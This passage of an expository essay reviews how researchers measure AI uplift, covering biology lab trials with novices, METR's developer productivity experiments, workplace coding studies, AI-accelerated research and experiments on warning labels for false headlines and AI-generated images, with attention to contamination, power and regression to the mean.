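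Given the controls' actual success rate, the researchers calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3. An odds ratio of 2 means twice as many successes for every failure, which here would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. If LLMs had nearly doubled the completion rate, the trial would probably have missed it. By the standard formula, the same one-sided test would need about 315 people per arm, four times as many as the trial had, for an 80% chance of detecting such an effect.

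The trial had only nine successes, so a few people could have changed the result. If two of the five successful controls had failed and two more people in the LLM arm had succeeded, the completion rate would have been twice as high with LLMs as without them.

Unlike the bias from contamination, this uncertainty shrinks as more people take part. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial leaves it unclear whether LLMs multiply a beginner's chances. The interval for the difference in percentage points is more informative. It runs from 9.9 points worse with LLMs to 6.9 points better, which excludes an improvement close to the 21.6 points that the researchers had planned for.

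### New models and practice during the trial

The LLM arm gained access to OpenAI's GPT-5 on 7 August and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August. Based on Hong and colleagues' day numbers, these were sessions 28 and 35, so GPT-5 was available for the last 12 of the 39 sessions and Opus 4.1 for the last five.

The change in models during the trial does not bias the comparison between the arms, because both worked through the same weeks and the blocks kept the controls from using the new models, at least in the laboratory. But it means the trial measured the effect of access to a changing set of models, most of them older than GPT-5. The treatment differed between June and August, which violates the stable-treatment part of SUTVA.

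These results can't isolate the effect of GPT-5, because people who still had tasks to finish in August were not a random sample of the participants and had by then practised for weeks. The releases also make it harder to compare tasks. The last task opened at session 23, so GPT-5 was available for 12 of its 17 sessions. This task had the highest ratio of LLM successes to control successes of the five, 1.58. The newer model or the nature of the task might explain this, but so might chance, since the confidence interval runs from 0.57 to 4.43.

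Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, wrote in a post for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that four frontier models were released during the trial. Its result applies to mid-2025, and there is some evidence that it is now out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks, concentrating on a task in which participants had to choose the right materials from a stock, which they could do entirely at a computer.

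The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 people in the LLM arm who requested materials as having requested the correct ones, but many of them had requested several, some right and some wrong. According to their notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded at the hands-on part, and 12 did. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that bad advice from the models partly caused the low success rate, and report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

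A repeat of the trial with current models might still not show a large benefit. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that people who started with the wrong materials might have failed at the bench anyway. Their count covers only the LLM arm, so it cannot show how much better those people would have done than controls. The count does weaken the view that lack of manual skill alone held participants back.

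People who repeat the same procedures for eight weeks get better at them, with or without an LLM. Like any trend that both arms share, this improvement cancels out of the comparison. If LLM users learn more from each attempt, the extra learning is part of the effect the trial was designed to measure.

The length of a trial affects how large a difference it finds. In the first task, which tested how accurately people measured out liquids, the median participant with an LLM passed after about two days and the median control after three. By the end of the study, practice had mostly closed the gap, and nearly equal shares of the two groups had passed. A two-day trial would have found a clear advantage for LLMs in this task.

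### Other trials in biology and cybersecurity

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, December 2025) describes a smaller laboratory trial with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. The task took about three days. The researchers kept participants apart and watched them work, mainly for safety, but this also made it hard to use a forbidden chatbot unnoticed.

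On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT and one of the five controls completed the task. If ChatGPT made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. When participants in either group got stuck, an expert helped them to continue, so a group that got stuck more often would have received more help. If ChatGPT prevents people from getting stuck, this help will have narrowed the gap between the groups. This resembles contamination even though no control used a chatbot, because an expert who explains the next step gives the same kind of help as a chatbot.

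Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that studies like theirs should concentrate on how AI helps people rather than on statistical significance, because participants vary widely and the outcomes are hard to measure. They learned useful details from close observation, such as that an earlier version of ChatGPT kept telling people to press a red button their equipment did not have. But observation alone cannot establish whether a person would have managed without the chatbot.

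Trials of computer-based tasks are easier to run, and the effects they find can be much larger. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours of work. They report that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as controls, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The LLMs included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which were also available in the Active Site trial, so differences between the models are unlikely to explain why the effect was so much larger here. The difference in tasks is a more likely explanation, since a novice can copy a chatbot's answer to a computer-based problem but still has to carry out laboratory work by hand.

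Zhang and colleagues relied more on trust than Active Site did. They told controls not to use LLMs and to switch to a search view without AI summaries. They recorded every use of the LLMs on their own platform but acknowledge that they cannot rule out use elsewhere. They note that most participants in the written tasks had little reason to cheat, because they were staff who worked on site and were paid by the hour, with no reward for right answers.

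Such weak enforcement would be a serious problem if the trial had found no effect. It matters less for a large positive result, because controls who secretly use good chatbots make the effect look smaller. The lack of a reward for right answers is more of a concern because it could exaggerate the effect. It removes a motive for cheating, but it may also remove a motive for persisting with difficult questions, and controls who know they have the worse tools might give up first.

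Ten of the 57 participants worked through many tasks over two months, alternating between having LLMs and not having them. This design compares each person with themselves, so differences in talent cancel out, and it spreads practice almost evenly over the two conditions. But what someone learns from an LLM during one task may help them with a later task they do without one. Separate rooms cannot prevent this spillover within one person, which would usually make the LLM look less useful. The other 47 participants, who did the coding tasks, avoided this problem because they stayed in one condition and mostly did a single task each.

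A new model, Claude Opus 4, also became available halfway through this study, but only 11% of participants used it, and Zhang and colleagues found no significant influence on the results. As a precaution against such changes, they had participants in the written tasks always work on whichever set of problems had the fewest completed answers, so that a change halfway through would affect all sets about equally.

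AI companies run uplift trials too, but outsiders often know less about them. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2025 laboratory trial by Anthropic, which had eight participants and found no evidence of uplift. It also lists a trial in which Claude Opus 4 improved performance 2.53-fold and Claude Sonnet 4 1.70-fold. Anthropic's report on the Claude 4 models describes a trial of AI help with acquiring and planning biological weapons. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, uses this trial as an example of evidence that loses value if third parties cannot examine the method. Unless a company describes how it kept the control group from using other chatbots, readers cannot judge how much contamination may have lowered the measured uplift.

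In cybersecurity, *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes a crossover trial of whether LLMs help software developers to repair security flaws. Each developer works both with and without an LLM, and the researchers aimed to recruit 60 freelancers. The trial takes place entirely online, so no researcher is in the room to see whether a developer has a chatbot open on another screen. Participants receive a fixed payment whatever they achieve, which reduces the incentive to cheat, as in Zhang and colleagues' study. But many developers use AI tools every day, and some may use them out of habit even when they are meant to work without them. Supervising developers in a room would prevent this, but the trial would recruit far fewer of them.

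### An internet without AI

Few people outside a study work under the conditions of a strictly isolated control arm. Active Site's controls searched the internet with AI summaries removed, and they could not post a question on a forum or email a friend who knew some biology. Outside a study, someone who cannot use one chatbot opens another. McCaslin and colleagues quote a definition of uplift as improvement relative to "status quo tools" such as internet search, and search engines now often show AI answers by default. One could therefore object that the researchers removed something that belongs in the comparison.

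The right control group depends on the decision the trial is meant to inform. Suppose 5% of beginners complete a procedure without any AI, 9% with the chatbots already on the market and 10% with a new one. A company deciding whether to release the new chatbot needs to know how much it adds to existing ones, here 1 percentage point, so the controls should have access to those. A government that wants to know how much chatbots in general have increased the danger needs the full 5-point difference, which requires a control arm without AI.

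An isolated control arm also provides a more stable reference point. If controls could use the same AI tools as the public, their success rate would tend to rise with each new release. A series of trials might then find an uplift of 1 percentage point every year, even though the success rate of beginners with AI rose from 10% to 40%. Righetti counts the baseline for beginners' abilities among the main benefits of the Active Site trial, because researchers had disagreed about those abilities and can now compare later results with the baseline.

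The objection is also less damaging to a null result than to a positive one, because isolation makes the contrast between the arms as large as possible. If a set of LLMs adds little for people who have no AI at all, another LLM of similar ability will probably add even less for people who already have several. Zhang and colleagues' large effect needs more caution, because the rise from 5% to 17% is a gain over an internet without AI, not over what most people have. One of their results illustrates how much the comparison matters. When they gave everybody the scientific paper explaining the key method for one set of problems, the LLM group's advantage disappeared (53.4% against 58.2% for controls). They suspect the paper was the reason, although a missing part of the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected these problems.

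Isolation also restricts the people who have the AI. Active Site's LLM users could not continue a conversation at home in the evening or take a confusing answer to a biologist. But the researchers gave them models without the safety filters meant to stop a chatbot from answering dangerous questions. Righetti writes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate what AI does in the real world. He mentions two reasons to suspect an underestimate. Beginners may take a long time to learn to use a model well, and other companies may need months to build tools that make it more useful.

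## Uplift measured in ordinary work

Active Site could keep its control group away from chatbots because it controlled the laboratory. People at work often have AI tools open, so researchers who want a comparison without AI have to ask them to give those tools up. METR has asked software developers to do this in two experiments. In the first, early in 2025, AI made them slower. By the second, many developers relied on AI so heavily that they avoided working without it, and the results were no longer clear.

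### Sixteen developers in early 2025

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited sixteen developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

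Every developer worked under both conditions, which is important in a trial of only sixteen people. With two groups of eight, one or two unusually fast developers could have decided the result. Developers also listed their tasks before the random draw, so the condition they were assigned could not affect how they divided the work. Many studies count finished pieces of work, and a developer with AI may simply cut the same work into more pieces.

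The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Tasks with AI took 19% longer than tasks without it (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), after adjusting for how long the developers had expected each task to take without AI. A plain comparison of average times gives 34%, because by chance the tasks with AI were slightly harder. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

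Contamination was low. Becker and colleagues checked developers' screen recordings and found AI use in 3 of the 54 recorded tasks where it was not allowed. They had already excluded one developer who broke the rule repeatedly. In about 16% of the recorded tasks that allowed AI, developers never prompted a model. If these recordings are typical, the share of tasks with AI use differed by about 78 percentage points between the two conditions. The dilution formula then gives a slowdown of about 24% from actually using AI, so non-compliance cannot have produced the measured slowdown.

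### What one task can pass on to the next

As in the part of Zhang and colleagues' trial where participants alternated between conditions, what a developer learned from AI on one task could affect a later task without it. One developer asked Cursor how the project tested a certain kind of change, and it found testing code that the developer hadn't known existed. The developer would presumably still have known about that code on the next task without AI. Such carry-over makes AI look less useful. But Becker and colleagues suggest that programmers' unaided skills may weaken as they rely on AI, which would slow the no-AI tasks and make AI look more useful.

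The researchers did not test directly for carry-over, for example by comparing no-AI tasks that followed an AI task with no-AI tasks that followed another no-AI task. That comparison would not be random, because developers chose the order of their tasks after learning which ones allowed AI, and they sometimes worked on several at once. The choice of order could also bias the study's result. If developers did the no-AI tasks when they felt fresh and left the others for later, work with AI would look slower than it was. No developer reported doing this, but the researchers could not rule it out. They did check whether growing skill with AI tools mattered by leaving out up to the first eight AI tasks each developer worked on, and the slowdown stayed about the same.

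Carry-over is still an unlikely explanation for the slowdown. Suppose AI cut task time by 20%, as the developers believed. For tasks with AI to appear 19% slower, carry-over would have to cut the time for no-AI tasks by about a third, which means AI would help more with tasks where developers could not use it than with tasks where they could. Anything developers learned from AI would also speed up their later tasks with AI, and a benefit shared by both kinds of task cancels out in the comparison.

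### How the spread of AI undermined the second experiment

METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had taken part in the first experiment, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero. METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because the spread of AI had changed which developers took part and which tasks they submitted.

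More developers than before declined to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers METR surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty by hand. Random assignment cannot correct for this, because it balances only the tasks that developers submit.

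Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length. AI cuts the time by 70% on 30 of them and by 5% on the other 70, so the average saving is 24.5%. If the developer keeps the first 30 out of the experiment, the measured saving is 5%, which is correct for the 70 submitted tasks but far too low for the developer's work as a whole. The bias is smaller when only some developers hold tasks back. If 40% of them withhold the 30 tasks where AI helps most and the rest submit everything, the measured saving is about 18%.

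Unlike contamination, this bias would remain even if nobody used AI on a no-AI task, because the experiment would still lack the tasks on which AI saves the most time. It also tends to grow as AI improves, since developers then have more tasks they would hate to do by hand.

The example assumes that developers know which tasks AI would speed up. Developers in the first experiment were wrong about whether AI helped them, but they were better at ranking tasks by how much it would help. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they had predicted savings of a third or more, and the slowdown grew as the predicted saving shrank. The developers who held tasks back in the second experiment were therefore probably right about which tasks AI would help with most, though they may have overestimated how much time it would save.

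Bias also arose after tasks were randomly assigned. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks that did not allow AI, and one finished none of them. If developers abandon the longest of these tasks, the remaining ones make work without AI look faster than it is. Suppose nine no-AI tasks take 2 hours each and a tenth would take 20. If the developer gives up on the tenth, the average falls from 3.8 hours to 2. In the first experiment, developers failed to deliver seven no-AI tasks and six AI tasks they had committed to, so this was much less of a problem.

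Even the time a task took had become harder to measure. By late 2025 many developers used agents, AI programs that can work through a task with little supervision, and did something else while they waited. Some then found it hard to say how long they had spent on the task they had given the agent. If they included the waiting time, AI would look slower than it was.

METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on AI's benefit, and that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier. This seems likely, but the conclusion rests partly on conversations with developers, whose impressions were badly wrong in the first experiment. METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. It is considering assigning each developer to work either with AI or without it for the whole study. Developers would then have less reason to hold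 back particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to take part.

### Why the two results cannot be subtracted

Tasks took 19% longer with AI in the first experiment and 18% less time for the returning developers in the second, less than a year later. Chance alone probably does not explain the gap. If the two results were independent, a rough calculation from their confidence intervals suggests that the ratio of task time with AI to task time without it fell by 31%, with an interval of about 5% to 50%. However, the AI tools were not the only thing that changed between the experiments, so the difference of 37 percentage points does not show how much AI's effect improved.

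METR cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to put up with working without AI. METR thinks this probably contributed to the refusals and the withheld tasks. If so, the pay cut made AI look less useful in the second experiment, and subtracting one experiment's result from the other's understates the improvement.

The choice of projects may have had the opposite effect. METR recruited the new developers from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. Becker and colleagues had found evidence that the size and age of the original projects contributed to the slowdown, so AI might have done better on the new projects even if the tools had not improved.

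Comparing only the returning developers avoids some of this problem, but just ten of the original sixteen came back, for a third of the pay, and they may never have been typical of the sixteen. Their second results should at least be compared with their own first results. They had also had more time to practise with AI, and the tools had changed from Cursor to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. People who ask whether AI has become more useful want to measure the effect of that change in tools. Each experiment randomised its tasks, but the difference between the experiments is a before-and-after comparison with no control group.

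### A company that set out to double its output

Workplace studies avoid the problem of refusals by using records of what people did anyway, but they don't assign AI at random. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' productivity within a year. The officer chose to measure this in pull requests, which are sets of code changes that developers submit for colleagues to review.

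The records cover 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In early 2025, the average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month. In April 2026 the average was 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. Like Ribicoff's figures for road deaths, this comparison includes the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime.

To remove the company-wide trend, He and colleagues used a form of difference-in-differences. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. The estimated gain shrinks as the adjustment for the trend becomes stricter:

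| Comparison | Output in April 2026 as a multiple of earlier output | Trends it leaves in |
|---|---|---|
| Company average before and after | 2.09 | All of them |
| Each developer before and after starting to use AI, with a single adjustment for the period after the announcement | 1.72 | Changes during that period |
| The same, with an adjustment for every calendar month | 1.46 | Changes that affected AI users and other developers differently |

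He and colleagues' main estimate of 1.46 has two parts. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, then kept rising as the developer used AI more. The second part accounts for over two-thirds of the estimate on a logarithmic scale. It is less certain because productive developers write more code in general, including with AI, so heavy use may partly be a result of high output. He and colleagues treat this part as an association and trust its direction more than its size.

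The trend was hard to separate from the effect of AI because so many developers adopted AI in the same period that few non-users were left to show what would have happened without it. He and colleagues also calculated the average gain over all the months after adoption, which is smaller than the gain by April 2026. With adjustments for each month, this average was about 22%. Two methods that compare adopters only with developers who have not yet adopted gave about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate the effect because they count the steep rise in early 2026 as part of the general trend. This may be right, but if almost everybody is using AI, the records offer little evidence of how much of that rise would have happened anyway.

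They had the same difficulty measuring the effect of new AI models. As a check, they pretended that a model had come out in August 2025, when none had. The fictitious release appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. The apparent gains from new models could therefore reflect the general rise in output and AI use.

Adjusting for the month does not remove spillover either. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. If developers who did not use AI spent more time reviewing their colleagues' code, they had less time to write their own. Their output would then understate what the AI users would have achieved without AI, and the estimate would be too high. Some developers whom the study counts as non-users may also have used AI tools that the company's usage logs did not cover, and this contamination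 would make the estimate too low.

A public target can also change what people count as work. Engineers could have met this target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, but the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines. Reviewing suffered instead, with the share of pull requests that a human reviewed falling from 89% to 68%.

He and colleagues suggest reading their estimates as an "upper bound" rather than an industry average, because the company had many new projects and did not limit spending on AI tools. The bound applies to what other companies can expect. The effect in this company could have been larger than 1.46, since the monthly adjustments may have removed some of AI's effect along with the trend.

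Comparing weeks instead of years removes most slow trends, but it makes the results sensitive to weekly changes in workload. In one study, 16,223 Microsoft engineers submitted roughly 40% more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most. An engineer with a lot of code to write in a given week will probably use AI more and also submit more pull requests, even if AI has no effect on speed.

### A comparison group from the year before

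Some researchers give up a concurrent control to avoid contamination. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They could see when a developer started using certain AI tools, but other developers might have used AI without leaving a record. They therefore matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week one year earlier, when AI tools were less common.

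The main measure of output was commits, the batches of changes that developers record. Autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, raised commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%.

Suppose an AI tool raises developers' commits by 50% and a busier year adds another 10 percentage points for everyone, so adopters' commits rise by 60%. Non-adopters' commits rise by 20% in the same year, with 10 points from the busier year and 10 from AI they use privately. Comparing the two groups gives an effect of 40%, which is too low because private AI use contaminates the control group. Using last year's developers as the control group avoids this contamination, but the estimate rises to 60% because it includes the 10-point trend.

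Demirer and colleagues ran a test that would probably detect a large trend of this kind. They applied the same method to developers who started using two non-AI tools, one of which was Dockerfiles, which help developers package software. In the Dockerfile test, the adopters were active in 2025 and their matches in 2024, so if 2025 had been a much busier year, Dockerfiles would have appeared to raise output. The effects of both tools were very small, which is good evidence against a large general trend, although people who take up AI agents may differ from people who take up Dockerfiles.

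The test also addresses the timing of adoption. Developers often try a new tool at the start of a busy spell, so the extra work can look like an effect of the tool. To reduce this bias, Demirer and colleagues chose matches who had submitted a pull request on the corresponding date a year earlier.

Demirer and colleagues estimate that autocomplete increases commits by 40%, while the randomised field experiments they cite found a gain of about 26% in pull requests. Because the outcomes differ, the gap does not show how much bias remains in the 40% estimate, but the two results are at least of similar size.

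The choice of outcome matters even more than the choice of comparison group. The 180% increase in commits came with a 30% increase in releases, the finished versions that developers publish. More new apps appeared in the main app stores, but total use of new apps did not rise. Demirer and colleagues think the people who review code and prepare releases have become the bottleneck. A company that counts commits could therefore report six times as much uplift as one that counts releases, even if both accounted for trends correctly.

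### Whether AI helps weak performers most

He and colleagues cite studies of writing and customer support in which AI helped less experienced workers most. Regression to the mean can produce a similar pattern when researchers sort people by an earlier score that partly reflects luck.

Suppose workers take the same invented test as the students in the earlier example (average 50, standard deviation 10, reliability 0.6). Half of them then get an AI assistant that adds exactly 4 points to everybody's score, and all of them take the test again:

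| | Bottom fifth on the first test | Top fifth on the first test |
|---|---|---|
| First score | 36 | 64 |
| Second score without AI | 41.6 | 58.4 |
| Second score with AI | 45.6 | 62.4 |
| Change in the AI group | +9.6 | −1.6 |
| AI group minus control group | +4 | +4 |

Compared with the control group, the assistant has the same effect on weak and strong workers. Without a control group, it would appear to help weak workers a great deal and slightly harm strong ones.

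A randomised trial can show whether AI really helps weak workers more. If it does, the gap between the AI group and the control group will be wider among people with low first scores. Researchers can check this by fitting a line to each group's results that predicts the second score from the first. In the example, both lines have a slope of 0.6, and the AI group's line is 4 points higher throughout. If AI helped weak workers more, the AI group's line would be flatter than the control group's.

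Becker and colleagues describe earlier research as showing that AI tends to compress the distribution of performance. Regression to the mean does not reduce the overall spread of scores, because as some people move back towards the average, others have a lucky or unlucky day and replace them at the extremes. If scores are closer together in the AI group than in a randomised control group, regression therefore cannot be the reason, but the test might be if it is too easy for the best workers to show any improvement.

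Regression to the mean is also much less of a concern when researchers group people by experience, because job titles and years of work don't fluctuate by chance the way a month's measured performance does. In software, studies that group people this way do not show that beginners gain most. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI use raised output by about 27% for engineers below senior level, 42% for senior engineers and 39% for staff engineers, the next level up. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), an analysis of more than 30 million commits by about 160,000 developers, found that AI seems to benefit experienced developers. The finding for writing and customer support may be real but not apply to programming.

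Demirer and colleagues report larger effects among less active developers. Regression to the mean is harder to rule out here, even with a comparison group, because they express each developer's output as a percentage of that developer's average over the eleven weeks before adoption. Suppose a developer who usually makes 4 commits a week had a quiet spell and averaged only 2. An AI tool then raises the usual output by half, to 6 commits, which is three times the recorded baseline. A matched developer without the tool, who had the same quiet spell, returns to 4 commits, twice the baseline. The estimated effect is therefore 100% of the baseline, although the tool raised usual output by only 50%.

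Subtracting the comparison group does not remove this error, because the low baseline inflates the tool's effect as well as the recovery. Demirer and colleagues recognised that noisy baselines bias their estimates upwards, but found the bias in the average effect to be very small when they used a 52-week baseline instead. The error is likely to be larger among the least active developers, since a group with low baselines will include many people who were having a quiet spell.

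### How far AI speeds up AI research

AI companies have a particular reason to measure uplift among their own staff, because if AI speeds up AI research, better models will arrive sooner and may speed it up further. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes an internal Anthropic study in which staff reported large gains and merged pull requests per engineer per day rose. The review argues that such figures measure the volume of output rather than productivity.

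Self-reports and increases in output have both overstated AI's effect elsewhere. METR's first group of developers thought AI had helped them when it had slowed them down, and in the main estimate by He and colleagues, AI accounted for only part of the rise in pull requests. More output can also create more work for other people. *Vibe Coding* reports data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Their individual gains persisted, but review times, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster.

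Anthropic's test for its models is based on the pace of progress rather than the amount of code. The threshold is a sustained twofold acceleration caused by AI. To apply the test, the company has to estimate how fast research would have gone without AI, given the same growth in staff, computing power and ideas. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's models improve twice as fast this year as last year. If extra staff alone would have raised the pace 1.25-fold and extra computing power 1.28-fold, together they account for a 1.6-fold increase. AI's contribution is then 2 divided by 1.6, or 1.25-fold, well short of the threshold.

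The answer depends heavily on those estimates. If extra staff and computing power had contributed nothing, the whole twofold acceleration would be due to AI. The contributions also overlap. A company may buy more computers because AI agents can run more experiments on them, and a researcher may get a good idea while discussing results with a chatbot. Requiring a sustained acceleration helps to exclude a single lucky discovery, but not steady growth in staff or computing power.

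A large uplift in coding may speed up research only modestly. If half of a research project consists of coding and AI makes coding twice as fast, the project takes 75% of the original time, so research goes 1.33 times as fast. If the other half took as long as before, even instant coding would only double the pace. Demirer and colleagues found that gains shrank in a similar way between commits and releases. Research could speed up much more if an AI system also designed experiments and interpreted their results, because that would remove some of these bottlenecks.

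A randomised trial within a company would not settle the question by itself. Suppose the company gave a new model to half of its research teams a few months before the others. The early teams would share code and discoveries with the other teams, which would then speed up too. If the early teams worked 1.5 times as fast as before and the others 1.2 times as fast, the comparison would show a 1.25-fold acceleration, which leaves out the benefit the other teams got from the model.

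## Randomised trials of protective measures for users

When a social network labels some AI-generated pictures, people may take a missing label as a sign that a picture is real. The labels then also change how people see the unlabelled pictures, which a researcher would naturally use for comparison. In some trials of chatbots and wellbeing, every participant used a chatbot, so the results could not show what would have happened without one.

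### Warnings on false headlines

In 2017, Facebook was marking some false stories as disputed by fact-checkers. Fact-checkers can examine only a fraction of what people post, so an unmarked story might be true or just unchecked. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) argued that warnings on some false stories make the others more believable, and that even a perfectly rational reader should react this way. Suppose 50 of 100 headlines are false and fact-checkers mark 25 of them. Of the 75 unmarked headlines, 50 are true, so a reader who knows this should give an unmarked headline a 67% chance of being true, up from 50% without the warnings.

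In the first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. A control group saw no warnings, while everyone else saw a "Disputed" tag on six of the false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, false headlines scored 0.220 on average in the control group. In the group with warnings, tagged false headlines scored 0.187 and untagged ones scored 0.229. Both effects were small, but the unwanted increase for untagged headlines was just over a quarter as large as the intended decrease for tagged ones.

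The second experiment used a red "FALSE" stamp, which was much harder to miss. The 1,568 participants said which of 32 headlines they would consider sharing. One group saw no stamps, another saw "FALSE" on three-quarters of the false headlines, and a third also saw "TRUE" on three-quarters of the true ones. These are the percentages of headlines they would have considered sharing:

| Group | False, stamped | False, unstamped | True, stamped | True, unstamped |
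|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stamps | – | 29.8 | – | 40.9 |
| "FALSE" stamps only | 16.1 | 36.2 | – | 44.5 |
| "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps | 13.7 | 26.9 | 46.0 | 35.2 |

A researcher who had data from only the second group would compare 16.1% with 36.2% and conclude that the stamp cuts sharing by 20.1 percentage points. But sharing of stamped headlines was only 13.7 points lower than sharing in the group that saw no stamps. The other 6.4 points come from the rise in sharing of unstamped false headlines, so the first comparison exaggerates the benefit, as happens with displacement between platforms.

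In the third group, the error is in the opposite direction. Sharing differed by 13.2 points between unstamped and stamped false headlines within the group, but the "FALSE" stamp reduced sharing by 16.1 points compared with the group without stamps. "FALSE" stamps worked at least as well when true headlines had stamps too, but a researcher who lacked the group without stamps would think they worked much less well.

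Adding "TRUE" stamps also removed most of the misunderstanding. In the group with only "FALSE" stamps, 38.3% of participants thought that fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines, compared with 16.0% in the group with both stamps. However, the "TRUE" stamps also made people less willing to share unstamped true headlines.

Researchers also need the group without stamps to estimate the overall effect on false news, which depends on how much of it fact-checkers catch. With three-quarters of the false headlines stamped, average sharing of false headlines fell from 29.8% to 21.1%. If the effects on stamped and unstamped headlines stayed the same but only a tenth of the false ones had stamps, sharing would instead rise from 29.8% to 34.2%. Stamps would leave average sharing unchanged if just under a third of false headlines had them, as Pennycook and colleagues also calculate.

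They add that the implied truth effect may be weaker if people believe that most headlines go unchecked. This matters because they told participants in the second experiment that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines, which made a missing stamp a much stronger hint than on a real social network. Two-stage randomisation, which varies the share of labelled items between groups, could show how the effect changes with coverage.

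### Labels on AI-generated pictures

Labels on AI-generated pictures appear to have a similar but weaker side effect. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (2026), Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users twelve mock posts and asked whether the events in the pictures had really happened. Six pictures were generated or altered with AI, and six were real news photographs. One group saw no labels. The other two groups saw labels on three of the six AI pictures, which read "AI-generated" in one group and "Misleading" in the other.

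Both labels lowered the perceived authenticity of AI pictures by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unlabelled pictures were rated 0.019 higher (95% confidence interval 0.006 to 0.031), a change about a fifth as large. The increase was 0.024 for real photographs and 0.011 for unlabelled AI pictures, and only the first was statistically significant. If labels make only real photographs more believable, the spillover is a benefit, because people judge those photographs more accurately. But the difference between the two increases could easily be due to chance, and Pawelczyk and colleagues warn that their study was too small to settle this.

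A trend within the session could also have affected the estimate. The paper defines exposure to labels in two ways. The first counts everybody in a group with labels as exposed throughout. This dilutes the spillover, because the posts appeared in random order and about a quarter of the unlabelled ones would have come before the first label. The second counts a rating as exposed only once the participant has seen a label. Exposed ratings then come later in the session on average, so if people grow more trusting as they go through the posts, that would look like an effect of the labels. Comparing posts at the same position in each group would avoid both problems.

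*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* supports the effect with a much larger sample. In its two experiments, with 11,044 people in total, labelling only some content made the rest seem more authentic. Labels also made people less willing to believe and share posts whose claims were true.

By contrast, *It Works When It Works* reports only "limited evidence" of such an effect. Seeing labelled AI pictures hardly changed whether people thought later, unlabelled AI pictures were made by humans. The paper explains this as two effects that cancel out. The missing label makes a picture seem more genuine, while earlier labels make people more suspicious of pictures in general. The near-zero total is easier to trust than this explanation, because researchers can randomly assign labels but not the suspicion that follows from them. The result is also compatible with the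 German experiment, which found a small, non-significant gain for unlabelled AI pictures.

Labels can also affect content they were not meant to cover. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people to judge true and false claims with either AI-generated or human-made images. Labels reduced belief in false claims with AI-generated images, as intended. But they made people more likely to believe false claims with human-made images, and more hesitant to believe true claims with labelled images.

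Labelling every AI picture would not solve this problem, because a real photograph with a false caption would correctly have no AI label. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest testing a "human-made" label as a counterpart to the "TRUE" stamp. Such a label might make false captions even more convincing, because readers could think it guarantees the caption as well as the picture.

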